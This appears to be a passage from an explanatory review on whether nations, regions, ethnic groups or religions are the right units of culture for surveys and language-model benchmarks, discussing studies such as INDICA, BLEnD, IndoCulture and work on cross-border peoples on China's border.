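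A weak correlation can still be useful to someone who makes many decisions. Gerhart notes that a share of 6% corresponds to a correlation of 0.24, about as good as some of the tests employers use to select staff. An employer who hires hundreds of people gains from such a test, even though it gives the wrong result for many applicants. Naming the country could likewise improve a chatbot's answers on average over millions of users, while leaving it wrong about many of them.

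### Do regions and ethnic groups cluster by nation?

Defenders of the country proxy also have evidence that doesn't depend on the between-country share. If national culture is real, regions of the same country should resemble one another more than they do regions elsewhere. Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, tested this with World Values Survey data from 299 regions in 28 countries. They used trial and error to choose 26 questions about values, several of them on what children should learn.

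Minkov and Hofstede used *hierarchical clustering*. The software starts with each region's average answer to every question and puts the questions on a common scale. It then joins the two regions with the most similar patterns of answers, treats them as one group, and repeats the process until all the regions form one tree. The researcher chooses how many clusters to cut the tree into. For Africa south of the Sahara, Minkov and Hofstede chose seven because they had seven countries. Where one cluster contained regions of several countries, they looked further down the tree for smaller clusters that matched a country.

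Of the 64 African regions, 58 grouped with the rest of their country. The exceptions were three regions of Burkina Faso and three of Zambia. This is impressive because colonial powers drew most African borders with little regard for the people living there.

Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, accepts the logic of the test but doubts that administrative regions are the right units to cluster. Governments draw regions for political reasons, and the data had 12 regions for small Rwanda but only 5 for large and diverse Ethiopia. If two ethnic groups with very different values are spread evenly over two regions, both regions will still have the national average.

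When groups are mixed unevenly across regions, regional averages understate the differences between the groups by less than when the mixing is even, but still by a lot. In the earlier example of the badly drawn provinces, northerners and southerners differed by 60 points, but the provinces differed by only 36. Similarly, regions could cluster by nation even if the ethnic groups in them did not.

Van Pinxteren clustered ethnolinguistic groups using data from Afrobarometer, a survey of 35 African countries in 2014 and 2015. He identified the groups mainly by the ethnic community, cultural group or tribe that respondents named. He included groups with at least 50 respondents and weighted each one to match its country's mix of gender and age. Of 187 groups in 26 countries south of the Sahara, 126 (67%) fell into their country's largest cluster.

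Five of the countries were also in the earlier test:

| Country | Regions in the largest national cluster | Ethnolinguistic groups in the largest national cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 10 of 13 | 3 of 3 |
| Ghana | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Mali | 6 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| South Africa | 9 of 9 | 8 of 13 |
| Zambia | 6 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Total | 41 of 47 (87%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

The drop from 87% to 63% fits the idea that grouping people by region hides ethnic differences, but the two studies also used different surveys, questions and numbers of clusters, which may explain some of the drop. In Burkina Faso the figure rose, though there were only three groups.

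The count of 126 groups in their country's largest cluster probably makes countries look more coherent than they are. Every country's largest cluster contains at least one group, so 26 of the 126 were certain. Zambia, for example, contributes one even though its four groups all fell into different clusters. Botswana, Lesotho and Madagascar contribute 22, but one language dominates in each and little division would be expected. Without those three countries, 104 of 165 groups (63%) are in their country's largest cluster.

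The choice of questions may also exaggerate how much values differ between countries. Afrobarometer mostly asks about government, and the 32 questions in the analysis include ones about the president's performance and the state of the economy. People with the same president may give similar answers without having similar values. Van Pinxteren also kept only questions that correlated with published country scores, which tends to select questions on which countries differ. Small samples have the opposite effect, because a group with 50 respondents can fall outside its national cluster by chance.

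In ten of the 26 countries, including Cameroon, Liberia and Namibia, all the groups clustered together. In five more, only one or two groups stood apart. The other eleven were much more divided. Uganda's 14 groups, for example, were spread over nine clusters, with no more than three groups in any of them. Van Pinxteren concludes that data on national culture are usable for some African countries but not others, and that researchers have to examine each country separately.

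Another limitation of both studies is that clustering shows which groups are most alike, but not how far apart they are. If the regions of one country all scored between 49 and 50 and those of another between 52 and 53, they would form two perfect national clusters, even though people in the two countries hardly differed. A researcher can therefore accept both that 58 of 64 regions cluster by nation and that country accounts for 4.2% of the variance among individuals.

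### Regions inside Russia

Minkov, Sokolov and colleagues (2023) later examined whether regions can themselves be units of culture. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* proposes that a country's regions qualify if an established dimension of culture reappears when researchers compare them, with similar causes and consequences. The study tested 60 Russian regions, using answers from 18,768 people to questions borrowed from the World Values Survey. That is about 313 people per region, which gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

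The regions differed along a scale from individualism to collectivism much like the one that separates countries. As with countries, these differences were related to wealth and latitude. Regions' positions on the scale were also related to their rates of innovation and the quality of their government.

This is consistent with the earlier cluster test, since Russia's regions could all resemble one another more than they resemble regions abroad and still differ systematically. But it weakens the idea that such scales measure something unique to nations. If wealth and climate are associated with individualism within Russia as well as between countries, some of what researchers call national culture may come from conditions like these rather than from nationality itself. Taras and colleagues found a similar role for wealth. Minkov, Sokolov and colleagues add that their test may not suit small,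 less diverse countries, whose regions may vary too little to justify comparing them.

### How alike national averages are

National averages also have much in common. Rystrøm and colleagues correlated the shares of people in favour on each topic between the countries in their study. All the correlations were positive, and most were between 0.7 and 0.95. The study included only countries that speak the four languages it tested, Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, so the range may not hold for a wider selection.

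Such high correlations are possible because some things are popular nearly everywhere and others almost nowhere. In an invented example, the shares of people in two countries who agree with four statements are:

| Statement | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Family is important | 95% | 95% |
| Most people can be trusted | 60% | 30% |
| Abortion can be justified | 50% | 20% |
| Taking a bribe can be justified | 5% | 5% |

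The correlation between the two lists is 0.90, although the countries differ by 30 points on two of the four statements. Their agreement on family and bribery is enough to produce this high correlation. A correlation of 0.9 between countries therefore doesn't mean their people agree on the subjects that usually interest researchers.

Because countries' answers are similar, a model that gave Denmark's true percentages to every user would probably correlate at 0.7 or more with most other countries, without knowing anything specific about them. On a similar correlation, the best models that Rystrøm and colleagues tested reached only about 0.4. Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the models' replies, since even repeated samples of real people from one country correlated at only 0.66 to 0.84. To test whether a model has learned what is distinctive about Portugal, a researcher could subtract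 the average of all countries from each question, then check whether the model's answers differ from that average where Portuguese answers do.

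## What changes when regions or ethnic groups replace the country

The surveys described so far measure attitudes, such as trust or respect for authority. Everyday customs could vary more or less within a country than attitudes do. Since 2024, several teams have tested language models on the customs and local knowledge of provinces, regions and peoples instead of nations. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) presents INDICA, a benchmark of this kind for India, which has 28 states, 8 union territories and 22 official languages. The researchers asked people in five parts of the country the same questions about daily life, then compared their answers with those of eight models.

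### Everyday customs in five parts of India

Madhusudan and colleagues took their subject matter from the Outline of Cultural Materials, an index anthropologists use to classify descriptions of societies. They chose eight domains (personal relations, education, clothing, food, communication, finance, festivals and traffic) and divided them into 39 topics, such as how to receive visitors. For each topic, they wrote three to eight sample questions and had GPT-4 produce more. They removed questions that were ambiguous, repetitive or about official matters such as government policy, which left 611 questions.

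The participants were five people from each of North, South, East, West and Central India, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All 25 had spent most of their lives in their region, and each answered every question. A region counted as having an answer to a question only if at least four of its five participants gave equivalent replies. GPT-4o first classified replies as equivalent or not, and two people then checked every case.

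Of the 515 questions that had an answer for at least one region of India, 132 had an answer for all five regions. The five answers were the same on 52 of those 132 questions (39.4%). Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that cultural common sense in India is mostly regional.

Agreement was highest on traffic and transport, at 22.6%, and lowest on festivals and rituals, at 1.8% (two of 109 questions). These rates appear to be shares of all questions in a domain, including those that some regions had no agreed answer to, so they should be compared with the 10.1%, not the 39.4%.

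| Question | North | South | East | West | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common gift for new parents | Jewellery | Bangles | Clothes | Clothes | Jewellery and sweets |
| Lucky fabrics for celebrations | Silk | Silk and cotton | No agreed answer | Silk | Silk |
| Festivals when shops offer most discounts | Diwali | Diwali and Pongal | Durga Puja | Diwali | Diwali |
| Are tinted car windows allowed? | No | No | No | No | No |

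The traffic result fits the argument that states shape the people who live in them, since rules about tinted windows can apply nationwide, while governments don't decide which festival brings the best discounts.

### What a single "Indian" answer would lose

If a researcher used the most common reply as the single Indian answer to the question about gifts for new parents, that answer would probably be clothes, since at least four people in the East and four in the West said clothes. It might win with as few as 8 of the 25 votes. A model would then get full marks for recommending clothes to everyone and none for recommending bangles to a user in South India, although at least four of the five southerners said bangles.

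How many regions a single Indian answer fits depends on how strictly the researcher matches replies. Under the study's rule, only East and West agree. But bangles are jewellery, and the Central answer includes jewellery, so a looser rule would group North, South and Central together. Jewellery would then become the Indian answer, fitting three regions instead of two. In a multiple-choice version of the same question, Madhusudan and colleagues give the Central answer as just "sweets", which would break up that group.

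The practical harm of mixing up regions also varies. New parents in the South would probably be glad of clothes, since the most common gift is rarely the only acceptable one. But when the question was about harvest festival games, the answer in the South was *jallikattu*, in which young men try to hold on to a bull, and in Central India it was kite flying. A model that gave one region's answer for the other would be wrong.

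### Chance, wording and strict matching

With only five people per region, some disagreement could be due to chance. Suppose there were no regional differences at all, and 80% of people everywhere gave the same answer to a question. The chance that at least four of five participants in a region would give it is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.74,

and the chance that this would happen in all five regions is 0.74⁵ = 0.22. Even in a perfectly uniform India, then, more than three quarters of such questions would lack an agreed answer in at least one region. The 10.1% figure therefore says little about regional differences.

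The 39.4% figure is harder to explain by chance. Two regions would give different answers by chance only if at least four of the five participants in one of them held the minority view. With two possible answers, such disagreement is most frequent when roughly 70% of people everywhere prefer one of them. Even then, chance would produce only about 8 questions out of 611 on which participants agreed within every region but regions differed, whereas the study found 80.

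This calculation assumes the participants were a random sample of Indians, which they weren't. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that Prolific may favour people who speak English and are often online. The same 25 people also answered every question, so if the five southerners happened to come from one state or one religion, the South would look distinctive on many questions at once.

The wording of the questions may also have encouraged differences. The instructions to GPT-4 required every question to begin with "In your region", as the sample questions did. This may have led participants to think of what is special about their region instead of what they share with other Indians.

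Strict matching probably causes more disagreement than chance does. Madhusudan and colleagues counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different practices. Their checkers overruled GPT-4o on 7.6% of its judgements within regions but 28.9% of those between regions, which suggests that equivalence is much harder to judge between regions. The two checkers always agreed with each other, but both could see GPT-4o's verdict. A better test would hide the verdict and the names of the regions.

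Requiring all five regions to agree also makes India look more divided than a comparison of two regions does. When any two regions both had an answer, they agreed on 60.1% to 68.3% of questions. South and East agreed least, North and Central most. Suppose each region independently gave the usual Indian answer 83% of the time. All five would then give it on

0.83⁵ = 0.39

of the questions, almost exactly the share in the study. In that case a single national answer would still be right for a given region five times out of six. The real regions aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that 39.4% is compatible with a national answer that is usually right.

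Regions also often failed the study's own test of agreement. Across 611 questions and five regions, people within a region agreed on an answer in 1,630 of 3,055 cases (53%), and in the East they agreed on 45% of questions. Madhusudan and colleagues point out that their South region alone includes speakers of Malayalam, Tamil, Kannada and Telugu, with different foods and festivals. Anyone who rejects "Indian culture" because Indians disagree would have to be nearly as doubtful about "East Indian culture".

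### Is the variation larger than between countries?

INDICA is good evidence that customs vary within India. It can't show that they vary more within India than between India and other countries, because nobody asked people elsewhere the same questions. Two Indian regions that agree on 64% of questions would seem very different if regions in different countries agreed on 63%, but very similar if regions in different countries agreed on 20%.

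A study could settle this by asking the same questions in several regions of several countries. Five regions in each of four countries would give 40 pairs of regions within a country and 150 across borders, and researchers would compare the average agreement in the two sets. They would need perhaps 100 people per region to compare the full spread of answers instead of applying a four-of-five rule. The people judging whether answers match shouldn't know where the answers came from. Including neighbouring regions on either side of a border, and peoples who live in several states, would help separate the influence of the state from that of distance.

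The nearest thing to such a study is an older paper, *BLEnD* (2024). Myung, Lee and colleagues wrote 500 questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, and put them to people in 13 countries and three regions: West Java in Indonesia, Assam in India, and Northern Nigeria. Five people from each place answered each question.

Myung and colleagues then counted how many words the answers from each pair of places shared. Indonesia and West Java were among the most similar pairs, which suggests that a province can share much of its everyday life with the rest of its country. The United States and Britain were also among the most similar, as were Spain and Mexico, so a common language or history can have a comparable effect across borders. The Indonesian result is weak evidence for treating a country as one culture, because Indonesia was the only country they sampled both as a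 whole and in part. Some respondents for Indonesia may also have come from West Java, its most populous province. Van Pinxteren's finding that ethnic groups cluster by nation in some African countries but not in others is another reason not to generalise from one pair.

Myung and colleagues also found that the most common answer to a question received an average of 3.16 votes out of 5. A question with that level of agreement would fail INDICA's four-of-five rule, even though most of the places studied were whole countries such as Greece and South Korea. Disagreement among people from the same place is normal, so India may not be unusual.

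When everyone is asked the same questions, some of them make no sense in some places. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, criticise BLEnD for asking about the main dish at Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate it. Myung and colleagues' own figures fit this criticism. "I don't know" replies were most frequent in Northern Nigeria, averaging 1.9 per question, compared with 0.4 in South Korea.

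### How models answered for Indian regions

Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have stronger successors. In the first test they named the region, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?", and asked each of the 1,630 questions 30 times. Another model graded the replies against the regional answers, giving full credit for a match and half credit for a reply that contained the core of the answer but omitted or added something.

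The models were fully correct on only 13.4% to 20.9% of questions. With half credit included, they scored 49.5% to 52.6%. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models' answers reflect Indian customs in general but lack regional detail.

The figures are low largely because the replies are long. The researchers examined 100 of Claude's partly correct answers and found that the only fault in 89 of them was extra material. If that sample is typical, about 81% of all Claude's replies contained the regional answer, usually among other material. This doesn't prove that the replies were specific to the region, because a list of customs from all over India would often include the right one. Researchers could check by also scoring each reply against the other four regions' answers. If a reply about the South matched the North's answer equally well, naming the region would not have helped the model.

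The models' ranking also depended on how replies were scored. Qwen3-VL had the most fully correct replies (20.9%) but also the most wrong ones (17.8%), while Claude had the fewest wrong replies (10.6%) but was near the bottom for fully correct ones (14.1%). All eight models' overall scores were within 3.1 points of each other, so INDICA gives little reason to prefer any one model.

For the second test, the researchers used 79 questions on which at least three regions had different answers. They offered these answers as options without naming any region, and recorded which region's answer each model picked. A model with no regional preference would pick each region's answer about 20% of the time. All eight models picked answers from Central India (24.7% to 28.8%) and North India (22.4% to 26.1%) more often than that, and most picked answers from the West and the East less often.

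This finding is more useful than the low scores, because a benchmark with one Indian answer per question couldn't have revealed it. But the 20% baseline weights each region equally, regardless of population. A model that always chose the most common answer among Indians would also favour the populous regions, and a developer might reasonably want that when the user has given no clue about their region. With only 79 questions, the percentages are also uncertain.

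Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from the dominance of Hindi in Indian text online, from software that handles other Indian languages less efficiently, and from Bollywood. The first two explanations are plausible, though the study didn't test them. Bollywood seems a less likely cause because, although it makes films in Hindi, it is based in Mumbai, in the neglected West.

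### An Igbo benchmark

Uzor and colleagues built their test around a people, the Igbo, instead of a region. About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. The researchers drew 296 questions from community sources in two states, Imo and Ebonyi, and had native speakers check each one. The questions cover kinship, festivals and religion, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. One is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts.

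Each question appears in English and in Igbo, both as multiple choice with four options and as an open question that requires a short explanation. The wrong options represent particular mistakes. For example, one Igbo proverb teaches that people share things first by extended family and then by household, and a wrong option replaces this with the Western idea that everyone should receive an equal individual portion. Other wrong options borrow customs from other peoples or generalise about Africa as a whole.

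An Igbo-speaking linguist graded the models' open answers to 59 of the questions. Uzor and colleagues compared how often each model chose the right option on those questions with how often it gave a fully correct explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, chose the right option 97.2% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26.0% of the time. GPT-4o mini scored 87.0% and 2.3%. No model except Gemini exceeded 4.5% on explanations.

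Most models' explanations were about as inaccurate in English as in Igbo, so their errors came more from missing knowledge than from weak Igbo. This is a reason to be cautious about multiple-choice tests of any culture. The size of the gap is less certain because one person graded all the answers and the models are old.

We can learn little from the benchmark about what changes when the Igbo replace Nigeria as the unit, because Uzor and colleagues didn't ask the same models comparable questions about Nigeria as a whole, or about the Yoruba or Hausa. They did test units smaller than the ethnic group by telling models to answer as people from Imo or Ebonyi, such as a professor or a widow. Scores for the two states differed by only 0.1 to 0.6 points, but the correct option was the same for both, so detailed knowledge of Ebonyi couldn't affect the gap. Testing a smaller unit requires questions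 whose correct answers are specific to that unit.

### When the order of the models changes

Someone choosing a model for a country may not mind if every model does badly in the same province, as long as the best model nationally is also the best there. Three benchmarks allow at least a rough check of whether it is.

*IndoCulture* (Koto, Mahendra and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 of Indonesia's provinces. Two long-term residents of each province wrote short scenes with three possible endings. In one scene, an Acehnese groom wears a different blade at his waist in each ending. Of the 2,429 items, 76% concern customs specific to one province. The models in the study are now far out of date, but *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) still describes the dataset as the most comprehensive on Indonesian culture.

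*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,132 questions about the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica. Most test facts, such as which industry is unusually important around the town of Oyonnax, and relatively few concern customs.

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 combinations of language and place for a competition between teams. The additions include the Basque Country and separate sets of answers from Mandarin, Malay and Tamil speakers in Singapore.

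| Benchmark | Units compared | Gap in scores | Where the overall leader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koto and colleagues | 11 Indonesian provinces, on province-specific items | GPT-4: 89% for Bali, 63% for East Java | 3 provinces, by 1 to 5 points |
| Almeida Carneiro and colleagues | 13 French regions | 12 points between the best-known and least-known regions | 5 regions, by 1 to 2.5 points |
| Ousidhoum and colleagues | 3 language communities in Singapore | GPT-4.1: 81% in Mandarin, 65% in Tamil | Malay by 4 points, Tamil by 14 |

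In Indonesia and France, the models' scores changed much more than their ranking. Llama 3 beat GPT-4 in West Java, West Sumatra and Papua, but its largest lead, in West Java, was only about six questions. The French results, which compare 32 downloadable models, are similar. Luciole-23B, a model trained mainly on French text, came first overall and in eight regions, and lost the other five by two to six questions. Differences this small could easily reverse with a new set of questions.

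The 26-point gap between Bali and East Java is too large to dismiss. Koto and colleagues suggest that models do well on Bali because tourism has produced so much writing about it. An average for Indonesia would hide the models' weakness on East Java from a developer whose users live there.

Singapore is the exception. GPT-4.1 tied for the best average across all the new short-answer tests and led in Mandarin, but a team called K-NLPers beat it in Malay and Tamil with a system that combines a general model with others specialised by continent and country. The result may reflect language as much as culture, since the scoring compared the exact words of each answer after adjusting for grammar. Another team had people grade its Persian answers, and the score was 18 points higher than the automatic one.

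Testing by region also changed a conclusion in two of these studies. When Koto and colleagues added "Indonesia" to questions that had named no place, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 69.1% to 71.8%. Naming the province raised it by more, to 75.9%, so a study that named only the country would have underestimated the model's knowledge. In France, Luciole lost its lead on 220 questions about regional words and expressions, where the more general Mistral-Nemo did slightly better. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues suggest that collections of French text contain as little regional French as multilingual ones do.

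Some of these gaps may disappear with stronger models. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered about 95% of the French questions correctly, which leaves little room for regional differences. But an earlier Gemini model wrote the questions, which may have raised its score.

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) examines ethnic diversity without dividing countries into groups. It uses World Values Survey answers from five ethnically uniform countries, such as Japan and Greece, and five diverse ones, such as Malaysia and Peru. It applies *cultural consensus theory*, a statistical method from anthropology, instead of setting a threshold such as four out of five. The method measures how closely people's answers follow one common pattern, weights each person by how closely they follow it, and takes the weighted average as the group's answer.

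If three people answer 4, 4 and 1 on a scale and have weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the group's answer is

(0.9 × 4 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) = 3.7,

compared with a plain average of 3. The order of the ten models was broadly the same in the two sets of countries. How often the models' group answer matched the human one didn't differ significantly between them either. This suggests that ethnic diversity alone doesn't make a country harder for models to represent. But the method gives little weight to people who depart from the main pattern. In a diverse country these may be members of a minority with a consistent pattern of their own, so the method could miss the very failure that critics of the country proxy expect.

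Two further benchmarks divide China by region, but neither is mainly about customs. *RegioZH* (2026) tests whether models understand local words from five regional varieties of Chinese. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) tests them for prejudice about people from different parts of the country.

National benchmarks can also influence how developers build their systems. Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge that they defined culture by national borders to make collecting answers practical. The third-place team in their multiple-choice contest instructed its system to prefer nationally prominent customs wherever regions differ. This makes sense in a contest where each question has one correct answer per country, but a chatbot following the same instruction would give a user in South India the national answer even when the South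 has its own.

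## What changes for peoples, religions and diasporas that cross borders

Replacing India with South India, or Nigeria with the Igbo, gives a smaller unit of culture that still lies inside one country. This doesn't help with a *trans-border community*, a people whose homeland lies in more than one state, such as the Kurds or the Sami. Dividing Norway into smaller units, for example, still leaves out the Sami of Sweden. Religions and diasporas raise the same problem on a larger scale. To study any of these groups, a researcher has to combine parts of several countries.

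Combining national surveys can make the sample of a cross-border people large enough to use. Suppose a people makes up 2% of one country, 3% of a second and 4% of a third, and a national survey interviews 1,200 people in each. The three surveys will reach about 24, 36 and 48 members. Each sample is below the minimum of 50 that van Pinxteren set for African ethnic groups, but the combined 108 give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The researcher must first recognise them as one people, which can be hard because neighbouring governments often give the same people different names, and some don't list it at all. The researcher must then weight each sample by the number of members who live in that country.

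### Nine peoples on China's border

In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) studied how language models describe nine communities that live on both sides of China's south-western border: the Lahu, Hani/Akha, Wa/Va, Dai/Thai, Dulong/Rawang, Lisu/Lisaw, De'ang/Palaung, Miao/Hmong and Jingpo/Kachin. They looked for *identity ossification*, their term for a model's tendency to reduce an identity that crosses borders to a single national one. An answer can describe a community's life in China accurately and still have this fault if it presents the members in China as the whole people.

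For each community, the lead author compiled a reference card from ethnographic, historical and linguistic research, and people with community ties or regional expertise reviewed it. The card covers where the community lives, what its people call themselves, how they migrated, which customs continue across the border, and their religion. The researchers used the cards to write 11 open prompts per community in English and Chinese. They gave these to GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which produced 396 answers in total. They also asked each model a separate yes-or-no question about the same cross-border link, so that neither answer could hint at the other.

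A language model, Claude Sonnet, scored each open answer from 1 to 3 on four dimensions, for a total between 4 and 12.

| Dimension | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties across the border | Not mentioned | Mentioned briefly | Described explicitly |
| Identity | A fixed category | Some hesitation | Fluid identity accepted as legitimate |
| Cultural continuity | Peoples treated as unrelated | Similarity noted | Shared origins described |
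| Organisation of the account | Built around one state | Built around several states | Built around the community |

The Dai/Thai card shows roughly what a good answer would include. *Dai* is an official Chinese category that covers several groups, among them the Tai Lue of Xishuangbanna. *Tai* is the wider name for peoples with related languages, including the Shan in Myanmar, the Lao in Laos and the northern Thai. *Thai* usually refers to Thailand or its citizens. Many of these peoples share Theravada Buddhism, water festivals at New Year, palm-leaf manuscripts and stilt houses, and they had their own political centres before modern states fixed the borders.

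One prompt asks for the history of the Dai. A hypothetical answer that called them one of China's 56 ethnic groups and traced their history through the Chinese dynasties would score 4, even if every date were right. Adding a final sentence about similar peoples in Thailand and Laos would raise the scores on two dimensions to 2 points each, for a total of 6. An answer could reach 12 by starting with Tai-speaking peoples who moved along the river valleys, explaining how later borders divided them, and accepting that someone can be both Dai and Thai.

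Single-nation framing appeared in 32.8% of all answers. The rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 in English and 62.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in Chinese, and it was higher in Chinese for both models. These percentages count answers that fit at least one of five patterns and aren't calculated from the 4-to-12 score. The researchers had drawn up the patterns by reading low-scoring answers.

| Pattern | What the answer does | Answers | Average score |
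|---|---|---|---|
| Political substitution | Talks about state minority policy instead of the question | 14 | 4.93 |
| *Minzu*-frame lock | Presents the people mainly as a Chinese minority (*minzu* is the official term) | 66 | 5.48 |
| Administrative compression | Reduces a question about belonging to official registration | 19 | 7.21 |
| Acknowledging but sidelining | Mentions ties across the border as an afterthought | 66 | 7.26 |
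| Denial of continuity | Denies or limits a tradition that the card records as shared | 18 | 8.11 |

Some answers fit several patterns. One example of the first pattern is DeepSeek's reply when asked in Chinese whether someone could identify as both Chinese Jingpo and Wunpawng. It said that all ethnic groups are equal members of the Chinese national family, but did not answer the question.

### Framing or ignorance?

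The models' open answers were hardly better where they got the yes-or-no question right, so the problem doesn't seem to be simply that they didn't know about the links. The average score was 8.50 in the 316 cases where the model had the fact right and 8.35 in the 80 where it didn't, a difference that chance easily explains. Sun and colleagues repeated the test on Gemini-3.1-Pro, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and again found no significant difference (8.45 against 8.79).

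In the worst case, DeepSeek answering in Chinese, the model got 32 of 99 yes-or-no questions wrong and framed 62 open answers around a single nation. Even if all 32 mistakes were on the same items as those 62 answers, it would still have answered the yes-or-no question correctly for the other 30. One model confirmed that the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, then denied any such connection in its open answer.

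But a yes-or-no question is an easy test of knowledge. Each question was about a link recorded on a card, so the right answer seems to have been yes nearly every time, and a model that tends to answer yes would pass without knowing much. The researchers found that reversing the order of the two options had almost no effect, but this doesn't rule out a bias toward yes. Adding questions about false links would show whether there was one. DeepSeek's knowledge also seems unreliable in Chinese, where it gave the same answer three times in a row to only 71.7% of the questions. There is good evidence that missing facts aren't the whole explanation, but weaker evidence that they play no part.

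The names in the prompts may also explain some of the gap between languages. *Dai* is an official Chinese category, so "mainly in Yunnan" is a reasonable answer when asked where the Dai live. Sun and colleagues accept that Chinese may simply offer a ready-made national frame. They could test this by asking about the Akha instead of the Hani. If the answers then centred on Thailand, the choice of name would explain much of the result.

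Using a model as judge adds further uncertainty. To check the judge, nine annotators, one per community, scored 16 answers each. Their agreement with it was 0.75, where 1 is perfect, which is good enough for comparing averages but not for trusting individual scores. Annotators and judge worked from the same cards, so their agreement can't reveal a mistake in a card. The annotators checked only the scores, not the pattern labels behind the 10.1% and the 62.6%, which a model assigned. A gap that wide would remain despite a fair amount of mislabelling, unless the model was systematically harsher on Chinese answers.

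Sun and colleagues had planned to accept annotators who either belonged to the community or had training in ethnology, but they ended up requiring both because members didn't reliably know about the ties across the border. A link that many Dai in Yunnan have never heard of may matter more to historians than to them. The study is strong evidence that models often leave out part of a people, but it doesn't establish that people on the two sides of the border hold similar values today, which would take a survey on both sides.

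### Religion as a unit of culture

For religions, such surveys exist. White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, used World Values Survey answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries. They measured the distance between groups with the *cultural fixation index*, which adapts a measure from population genetics. As *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* explains, it captures how far the groups differ from what one would expect if everybody learned from everybody else. For one yes-or-no question and two groups of equal size, the genetic formula becomes

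index = (p₁ − p₂)² / (4p(1 − p)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who say yes in each group and p is their average. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other say yes, the index is 0.04. This is the same quantity as the between-country share, with religious groups in place of countries.

White and colleagues found that people with the same religion and level of commitment were more alike than other people, both within and across countries. This held when the researchers left out openly religious values, and when they controlled for demographic differences, geographic and linguistic distance, and government restrictions on religion. But country predicted people's answers better than religion did, and Norenzayan says in a University of British Columbia Q&A that the differences between countries were much larger.

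The two findings are compatible. Suppose that living in different countries adds 0.06 to the distance between two groups and having different religions adds 0.02. Buddhists in Thailand would then be 0.02 from Christians in Thailand, 0.06 from Buddhists in China and 0.08 from Christians in China. On these invented figures, country is the better label if only one can be used, but using both is better than using either alone.

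Akaliyski and colleagues found that religion adds very little to what nation explains, whereas White and colleagues consider its separate contribution robust. Both give nation more weight than religion, so they disagree mostly about whether religion's small contribution is worth including. It probably is for subjects close to religion, such as marriage or mourning.

A person's religious affiliation also doesn't show how religious they are. A model can't infer from the label "Catholic" whether a user goes to Mass. *Religion and global cultural diversity* examined answers from 640,110 people in 117 countries and found that they differ more on religion than on any other kind of cultural trait. The importance people attach to religion varies between countries 5 to 10 times as much as the importance they attach to family, politics or work. Differences between faiths explain part of this variation,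 but much of it comes from how strongly people engage with their religion, whichever it is.

According to *Cross-national variation in faith sharing across religious traditions*, most Japanese say they aren't religious, but they buy amulets, believe in spirits or in ancestors who have become buddhas, and pray at shrines for luck. A survey that groups people by the religion they name could put them with Swedish atheists.

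Large groups that cross borders can also hide as many internal differences as countries do. Keleg (2025), in *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, criticises developers for assuming that Arabs share one culture. That assumption also fits poorly with the different ratings Algerians and Saudis gave on the same Arabic questionnaire. Islam has several schools of law, and *IslamicMMLU* (2026) includes a test of whether models favour one of them. It also cites an earlier benchmark, IslamTrust, on which GPT-4 reached 66.5% alignment with consensus Islamic ethics. Measuring agreement with the consensus avoids a choice between schools, but it doesn't show whether a model follows a particular Muslim user's school.

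### Models that know the user's religion

Few tests replace the country with a religion, and most studies use both. Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025), in *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias*, gave models the age, schooling, religion, country and other details of World Values Survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions. The sample had 384 people from each of eight religious groups, including the non-religious. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Across five small models, average accuracy was 66.0% for Roman Catholics, 61.0% for Hindus, 56.0% for Buddhists and 55.1% for Muslims.

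Geography could explain much of this gap. When the researchers grouped people by region and ethnicity instead, accuracy was 67.6% for Europe but 54.0% to 55.9% for the Middle East, South Asia, Southeast Asia and North Africa, where a large share of the world's Muslims live. The models may have been less accurate for people from these regions whatever their religion.

The Singaporean data allow a comparison of religious groups within one country. Before any extra training, the small models that Tan and colleagues tested gave the most common answer among Chinese Protestants 49.4% of the time and the most common answer among Chinese Buddhists 44.4% of the time. Both groups are ethnically Chinese and live in Singapore, so neither ethnicity nor country can explain the difference, though schooling or the language spoken at home might. Training raised both figures by about 18 points and left the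 gap as it was.

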